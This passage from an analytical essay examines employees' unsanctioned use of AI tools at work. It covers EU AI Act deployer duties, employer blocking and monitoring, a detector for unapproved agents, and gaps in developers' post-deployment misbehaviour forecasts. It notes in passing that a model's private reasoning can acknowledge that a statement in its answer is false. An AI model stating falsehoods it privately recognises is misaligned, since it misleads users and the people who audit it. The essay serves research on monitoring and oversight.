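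A lack of known incidents is only modestly reassuring, though, because an incident becomes known only if somebody connects the error with the tool. If the lawyer had read the Victorian report less carefully, it would have stayed in the court's file as ordinary human work.

### Is the employer the deployer if it did not know?

The European Union's AI Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. For high-risk systems, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also inform workers before using such a system in the workplace, and in many cases inform the people affected by its decisions.

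Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An employer in December 2026 does not yet have these duties, but it will need to know whether they cover a tool it never approved.

There is a good case that an employer counts as the deployer even when it hasn't approved the tool. The definition mentions neither knowledge nor approval, and organisations can act only through people. A recruiter who ranks applicants with a private chatbot is doing the employer's work on the employer's time, and the employer benefits. The exception for personal activity doesn't apply, because the use is professional. If ignorance were an excuse, an employer could reduce its duties by not checking which tools its staff use. And if the employer isn't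 the deployer, the recruiter presumably is, which would leave one employee responsible for organising the training and oversight that the Act requires.

The case against applying these duties to the employer rests on the word "authority". The employer did not choose the system, has no contract for it, can't configure it or switch it off, and may have forbidden it. Most of the duties make sense only for somebody with that control, since a firm can't assign a trained supervisor to a tool it doesn't know about. It would also be harsh to treat a firm that trained its staff and blocked the obvious websites the same as one that did neither.

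The employer's position looks weakest when managers know about the use and accept the work. In the Victorian case, the team's knowledge would have made it hard for the department to argue that the worker had acted outside its authority. The employer has a much better argument if the employee deliberately evaded an enforced ban. Between these extremes, the wording of the Act supports either reading.

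Whether an AI system counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider (usually the developer) sets through its instructions, terms and marketing, so an ordinary chatbot isn't automatically high-risk. But anyone who changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties, which are heavier than a deployer's. It is debatable whether one recruiter's prompt changes a system's purpose in this sense. If it does, and the employer is answerable for the recruiter, the firm could become the provider of a high-risk hiring system it doesn't know exists. Legislators seem unlikely to have wanted that, which is a reason to interpret the rule narrowly.

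The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Unsanctioned use is common enough for developers to foresee, but most of it isn't misuse in the Act's sense. An employee who summarises a report with ChatGPT is using it for an intended purpose, even without the employer's approval. The concept would cover a nurse who used a scheduling system to decide which patients to treat first, even if the hospital had bought the system. The requirement therefore applies to use for unintended purposes and leaves employers to deal with use they haven't approved.

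Victoria's privacy law avoids much of this difficulty. OVIC asked whether the department had taken reasonable steps against a risk it should have known about, so it did not have to decide whether ChatGPT was operating under the department's authority. The reasonable-steps test seems better because an employer can defend itself by showing that it made a serious effort, but not by claiming ignorance of a risk it never looked for.

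### Do professionals check their work anyway?

Doctors, lawyers and social workers are responsible for what they sign, whatever tool they used to write it. OpenAI states that its rules do not replace professional duties. On this view, catching the model's mistakes depends on how carefully the professional checks the work, whether they use an unapproved tool or an approved one like Copilot. The Victorian department similarly warned in its response to OVIC that poorly checked text from secure, sanctioned AI is also a significant risk to accuracy. Its reviewers had found weak risk assessments in the same unit but couldn't confidently attribute them to AI.

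The objection is correct that approval doesn't make a text accurate, but it depends on people checking a generated draft as well as they check their own writing. The Victorian case gives some reason to doubt that they do. The worker used ChatGPT to save time, and thorough checking would have used up some of that time. The manager had no obvious reason to suspect that a passage about a child's toys had been written without any understanding of the case. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts involved a different task, but it also suggests that review is weaker than it looks.

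Suppose that 100 reports contain ten serious errors before anyone checks them, that authors catch 80% of the errors in their own writing, and that managers catch half of the rest. One error remains. If the authors use a chatbot to write the reports and catch only 50% of the errors, with everything else the same, 2.5 errors remain. To keep the final number at one, the chatbot could make no more than four errors in the 100 reports. Current models may well achieve this for some kinds of report. But these rates are invented, and an employee working alone with a private account cannot measure the real ones.

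Telling the manager that AI wrote a draft could make as much difference as using a better model. If managers who know this catch 80% of the remaining errors instead of half, the number that get through falls from 2.5 back to one. But an employee who discloses an unapproved tool admits to breaking a rule, so managers are least likely to be told when the employer has done nothing else to check the tool.

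The lawyer in Victoria had some warning because ChatGPT's prose was strange. Models in 2026 write much better than the one the worker used in 2023, and they would be less likely to describe that doll as a sign of good parenting. But when they make this kind of mistake, the surrounding text will probably read like the work of a competent social worker, so a reviewer who doesn't know AI was used will have less reason to check it closely.

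## What brings evaluations and actual use closer together

Remedies can reduce unsanctioned use, make it more visible, or change evaluations to cover it better. Employers have the most influence over the first two, while only developers and outside evaluators can do the third. Their efforts can conflict. For example, if a firm moves its staff from private ChatGPT accounts to ChatGPT Enterprise, it gains logs and control over its data, but the staff's conversations drop out of the sample OpenAI uses to forecast misbehaviour.

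### What employers can do

| Measure | Amount of unsanctioned use | What the employer can see | What the developer can sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking outside tools | Falls on work devices, but some use may move to private phones | Less, if use moves | No change for use that moves |
| Providing an approved tool | Falls if staff switch to it | More | Less, if the sample leaves out business accounts |
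| Monitoring | No change unless somebody follows up | More | No change |
| Training | Falls if staff broke rules out of ignorance | More, if staff become willing to talk about it | No change |

Nobody seems to have published a controlled before-and-after study of any of these measures. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found that most of the literature recommends measures without testing them, and that few studies use data from real organisations. The order to block 15 AI tools in Victorian child protection could have produced such a study, but no results appear to be public.

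The main evidence for blocking comes from one of the 27 Australian infrastructure operators. It blocked chatbots soon after ChatGPT became popular, and its leader reported no unapproved use. Acting early may well have helped, because staff hadn't yet formed a habit. At another operator, people were already using ChatGPT when it introduced its policies, and "the inertia of that has continued". However, the first leader could only report use that somebody had noticed, and the block removed the traffic that would have shown up in the logs. Other leaders feared that bans would push staff onto personal devices, where "we can't see it at all".

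Suppose 300 employees use private chatbots for work on their laptops, and the firm blocks them. If 180 stop and 120 switch to their phones, unsanctioned use has fallen by 60%, but the logs show a fall of 100%. They would show the same if all 300 had switched. To tell these cases apart, the firm would need to survey employees anonymously about their phone use.

Netskope, which sells blocking software, says that blocking has generally been very effective. It cites the number of AI apps it tracks, which rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the average organisation went from using 6 to using 8. This is weak evidence, because few firms would have wanted hundreds of new apps anyway. Netskope also points to the top 1% of organisations, which went from 47 apps to 89 and which it says have laxer controls. But it selected those organisations for their high app use, so the comparison can't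 show that lax controls were the cause. The apps that organisations block most often are ZeroGPT, which tries to detect AI-written text, and DeepSeek. The number of AI users still tripled, though blocking may have limited the range of apps.

Blocking a single tool is a more modest aim and probably more achievable. All the Australian operators had blocked DeepSeek on government advice, and staff who wanted a chatbot had many others to choose from.

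Providing an approved tool was much more common there. One leader told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that "if you don't give them the tools, they'll find a way". Some operators connected the approved tool to internal data or offered a secure space for experiments, which gave staff a reason to prefer it. Approved tools seem to have reduced the use of outside tools but not ended it.

Netskope's figures on the falling share of personal accounts are the closest to before-and-after data on approved tools. In the earlier example of an organisation that grew from 100 AI users to 300, about 160 more people had a managed account at the end of the year, but about 40 more used only a personal one. Approved tools may therefore have attracted new users more than they converted existing ones. The figures don't follow individuals, so many people may also have switched while newcomers started on personal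 accounts. Some employers block outside tools once the approved one is ready, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the block from that of the approved tool.

Monitoring was more common than blocking among the Australian operators. One recorded more than 1,300 data loss prevention events in a month, though a leader elsewhere said such software worked only "to some extent". Monitoring also let managers see which tools staff wanted and gave them a reason to talk with staff. When staff at one operator said they preferred ChatGPT or Claude, managers pointed out that some of the same models could be turned on in Copilot. Other operators displayed a warning about sensitive data, or left the chatbot available but switched off agent functions, which limits the damage a mistake can do even if staff don't change their habits.

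Nearly all the operators also relied on training, and many made it compulsory. The courses covered sensitive data but rarely mentioned unapproved tools, so they might make employees more careful about what they paste without changing which tools they use. Training is also unlikely to help much with the main causes of unsanctioned use, such as deadlines and poor internal systems, because employees who understand the rules still face these problems. Some researchers recommend an amnesty, in which staff can disclose their use of unapproved tools without punishment. This would mainly make existing use more visible and let the employer approve the harmless cases.

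A firm could test any of these measures by introducing it to teams in random order. For example, it could give 20 of 40 teams the approved tool now and the other 20 in three months, and compare the two groups' personal-account traffic and anonymous survey answers in the meantime. Companies often roll out software in stages anyway, so the survey would be the main extra work.

### Detecting agents on a laptop

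Agents are harder to monitor than chatbots because many of them don't run in a browser. The detector that Canale and Soulis built for Windows laptops looks for them in several steps:

1. It lists the running programs and their open connections.
2. It compares the connections with a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It ignores browsers, which web controls already cover.
3. If a program is connected to a model, the detector checks whether that program has also started a command line or a similar tool. A program that does both is a probable agent.
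4. It adds evidence from settings, installed software and past activity, using a list of 39 known AI tools.
5. It combines the evidence into one finding per tool and user, with a level of confidence. If the tool is unapproved and the confidence is high enough, the user gets a notice and has to acknowledge it.

The detector doesn't block anything. Canale and Soulis argue that most people who run unapproved agents mean well, and that it may be most useful to tell them that a policy exists and which tools it allows.

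The second step is necessary because behaviour alone can't identify an agent. Canale and Soulis divide what a detector can observe about a program into its behaviour, such as the commands it starts and the timing of its connections, and its identity, including the names of the services it contacts. Suppose one program asks a model what to do next and then runs commands, while another does exactly the same with an ordinary software catalogue in place of the model. Their behaviour is identical, so a detector that uses only behaviour must classify them the same way. It will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about the harmless script.

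The argument holds when an agent and a script behave identically, but real ones differ in small ways. For instance, a model's answer arrives in a stream of fragments, which a more sophisticated behavioural detector might recognise. Canale and Soulis tested only two simple behavioural rules.

The test covered 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that weren't agents, and nine harmless workloads, all run five times on one workstation. Three of the harmless workloads were counterparts of the agents, five were ordinary developer tasks, and one was a script that had inherited an AI-related setting but didn't use AI. The table counts a program as flagged if the detector flagged it in most of the five runs.

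| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | AI components found, out of 3 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for script-running programs | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Canale and Soulis's detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged an ordinary software installation as well as the twins. A developer who gets a warning every time they install a package will soon ignore the warnings.

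The detector's perfect score overstates how well it would work in a company. It found two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and it missed one of the 12 when Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights. They had also corrected earlier versions after they failed on some of the same cases, so those cases are not an independent test. Each scan began within seconds of an agent starting, but in normal use the detector would scan once an hour, and some of the evidence lasts only minutes. The catalogue also needs constant updating.

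Nine harmless workloads are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 28% of such workloads would still get through nine without an error about 5% of the time. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank detectors.

### What monitoring costs employees

The detector records which AI tools are on a machine and which services they contact. It doesn't read prompts or documents, and it discards passwords and keys. Data loss prevention software is more intrusive because it has to inspect what people type or upload, which can include private questions about their health.

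But Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even a list of tools, if updated every hour, adds up to a timeline of when each person works with an agent. A manager could use that timeline to judge somebody's working habits, which has nothing to do with security. To find unapproved agents, an employer needs to know the tool and the machine, but it has little reason to keep the times of use once somebody has followed up.

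European employers can't simply ask staff to consent to monitoring, because employees are rarely free to refuse. They would usually have to rely on their legitimate interest in security, collect only the data they need, and assess the effect on employees' privacy. French employers with at least 50 staff must also consult the works council before they introduce such monitoring.

The notice on the user's screen makes the monitoring more open. With Microsoft's own tool for finding AI agents, "end users are not notified or affected", according to Microsoft's guidance. Secret monitoring may produce a more complete list for a while, but if staff discover it, they have another reason to use AI on their phones instead. The on-screen notice can also become a nuisance, because it returns after every scan until the agent is gone.

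Canale and Soulis propose running the detector without notices on a pilot group for a few weeks, after informing and consulting staff, and reporting only totals for each tool. The trial seems worth the modest loss of privacy. It would show how often the detector is wrong on real machines, and it could provide the missing estimate of how many employees run unapproved agents. Developers could also use that estimate.

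### Filling the gaps in the sample

Developers don't have to wait for employers. The most direct remedy for a gap in the sample is to collect what is missing.

Attached files look like the best place to start. OpenAI's sample left them out because of a technical limit, not a legal one. Williams and colleagues suggest giving the simulator copies of the files a task needs, as they did with code. The consultant's conversation would then come with the client's report attached. The remaining difficulty is privacy, because identifying details are harder to remove from a scanned contract or a 12,000-row spreadsheet than from a short prompt.

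Conversations from business accounts are harder to use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, notes that privacy commitments to business customers can stop a developer from sharing information, and that the law may forbid sharing personal data from activity logs without consent. A customer could agree to let the developer replay its conversations inside the customer's own systems and export only the counts. OpenAI's researchers have already run automated classifiers over millions of ChatGPT Enterprise messages, so analysis without human readers is feasible. But the customers that agreed would probably be the less secretive ones, leaving law firms and banks under-represented.

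Sampling business accounts would correct a forecast for work as a whole, but it wouldn't add any unsanctioned use of private accounts to the data. It would still help with that problem by letting a developer compare the two kinds of account. If the model invents facts equally often in similar tasks on both, the developer can worry less about which kind an employee uses.

An easier improvement is to use more recent conversations. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more while a single model was in service than it did between models. They now think sampling only the latest traffic might have worked better than sampling a longer period, because it would reduce errors caused by changes in how people use the models, such as a sudden rise in agent use. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions while they were in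 service.

### Reporting by segment and reweighting

Even an accurate overall rate can mislead an office, as the error formula showed. Developers could publish separate rates for work and private use, for chats with and without attachments, and for each product. They would need larger samples because most faults are rare.

Suppose chats with attachments make up 5% of use and have 40 faults per 100,000 responses, while other chats have 10. A random sample of 200,000 responses would include about 10,000 from chats with attachments, and about four of those would have faults. An evaluator who saw only this sample could plausibly put the true rate for these chats anywhere from 11 to 102 per 100,000.

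If the developer instead took 100,000 responses from each group, it would find about 40 faults in chats with attachments and could narrow the range to between 29 and 54. It could then calculate the overall rate by weighting each group by its actual share of chats, which gives 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 10 = 11.5 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues propose this method, called stratified sampling, for rare and serious failures. It would work equally well for neglected kinds of office work.

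Independent surveys could supply the real shares of work use on private and managed accounts if a developer's own data don't cover them. But surveys usually count people rather than messages. If 40% of people who use AI at work use private accounts, and each of them sends half as many work messages as a colleague on a managed account, only 25% of the messages come from private accounts. A survey would have to ask how much people use each account as well as whether they use it.

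Even a rough survey of how much work is done on private accounts would be useful. In a hypothetical case, work on private accounts produces 40 faults per 100,000 responses and work on managed accounts produces 10. The overall rate is 22 if private accounts carry 40% of work messages and 29.5 if they carry 65%. But if the share is 40% and the private rate is 80, the overall rate is 38. In this case, a developer would gain more from measuring the fault rate on private accounts than from getting a more exact figure for their share. A survey can't supply that fault rate, and reweighting can't correct for a kind of use the developer has never tested.

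Reweighting also needs categories that a developer can recognise, and a developer usually can't tell whether an employer has approved the use. It could ask a small random sample of users, just after a work conversation, whether their employer provides the account and allows this use. With permission to link the answers to automated grades of the same conversations, it could directly estimate a misbehaviour rate for unsanctioned use. The estimate would be imperfect because some people would lie, refuse to answer or not know the rules, but it would still be better than having none.

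### Testing the set-up an employee would build

A developer doesn't need usage data to test a model with no business instructions and with approvals switched off, which is roughly what an employee gets from a home-made agent. This would correct the assumption that somebody has configured the product and is watching it.

OpenAI and Anthropic already do part of this when they test models with and without certain instructions. Existing tests of this kind concentrate on difficult cases, so it would be useful to add ordinary office tasks, such as finding a report on a shared drive and emailing a summary. The tests don't have to put real files at risk. In the coding simulation by Williams and colleagues, another model imitated the tools, and the same approach could let an agent with no approvals "delete" a folder that doesn't exist.

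The main obstacle is the number of combinations. Four settings that can each be on or off produce 16 versions of every test. A developer could reasonably start with two versions, one with everything a careful IT department would configure and one with none of it. The difference between the results would show how much of the model's good behaviour depends on the employer's configuration. To forecast from these results, the developer would also need to know how much use happens under each set of conditions.

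### Usage analysis and public conversations

Privacy-preserving usage analysis can estimate how common each task is without showing researchers individual conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, reports general patterns of use. According to Rao and colleagues, Clio's creators warn that patterns in one AI system may not hold in another, and they describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. For example, a category such as "writing reports" is safe to publish but not very informative, while "ranking staff for redundancy at a small water company" would be much more useful to an evaluator but might identify the manager.

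This kind of analysis could correct the task shares in a forecast, but it wouldn't measure misbehaviour unless the developer also graded the responses.

Public conversations such as WildChat let outsiders check a developer's forecasts, though less accurately than recent private data would. Outside evaluators also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which can include an acknowledgment that a statement in its answer is false. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat forecasts of faults in the model's conduct were off by a factor of 2.5 on average when the grader could read the reasoning and 3.1 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. They also don't know whether WildChat would work as well for other companies' models, since the conversations came from ChatGPT users.

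A newer collection with files and tools would be more useful, but people are unlikely to donate the conversations that matter most here. An employee who donated a chat containing a client's report would disclose the report a second time and reveal that they had already shared it with a model. Researchers could instead ask employees to reconstruct their tasks with invented clients and figures. These reconstructions would preserve the kind of request and the length of the document, but probably not the odd details that sometimes cause a model to fail.

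An employer with logs from managed accounts could also run its own simulation. Before switching to a new model, it can replay a sample of those logs with that model and grade the answers for the faults it cares about. This would give it a misbehaviour rate for its own work, which no developer's average can provide. The simulation would still miss AI use outside the managed accounts, so it works best once staff do most of their AI work with an approved tool.

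### What official guidance asks for

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025; working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake) asks developers to document much of what they know and assume about how their models are used. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must send the EU's AI Office a report on how people have used the model and how it expects them to use it. The report must explain the company's assumptions and uncertainties about use, and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for releasing the model would no longer hold. Widespread use without an employer's supervision could reasonably appear among the assumptions and uncertainties or among those conditions.

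Signatories must also monitor their models after release. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists eleven example methods, including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, privacy-preserving logging and collecting information about breaches of use restrictions. Companies must consider the list but needn't use every method. They must normally also give independent evaluators free access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which would help outsiders test how the model behaves without any configuration.

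These duties concern systemic risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. They don't cover an invented figure in a client summary, however often such errors occur in one office. The code also asks companies to record breaches of the developer's own use restrictions, so an employee who follows OpenAI's policy but breaks the employer's rules hasn't committed that kind of breach.

NIST's work so far sets no requirements. The agency held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners wanted trusted standards and were often unsure what to monitor. They name unsanctioned use as one difficulty, since staff with authorised tools may still take some questions to a personal account. One participant complained of "not knowing who's using what systems where". They also cite earlier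 research which found that developers don't know how people use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it to them. An employer can't report use it doesn't know about, so better reporting between companies won't be enough to address unsanctioned use.

A developer could go further than either document by publishing, with each forecast, which plans, file types and settings its sample excludes and roughly what share of use each represents. Williams and colleagues already list what they excluded. Adding the shares would let an employer work out how much worse the model would have to behave in the excluded use for the forecast to be seriously wrong.
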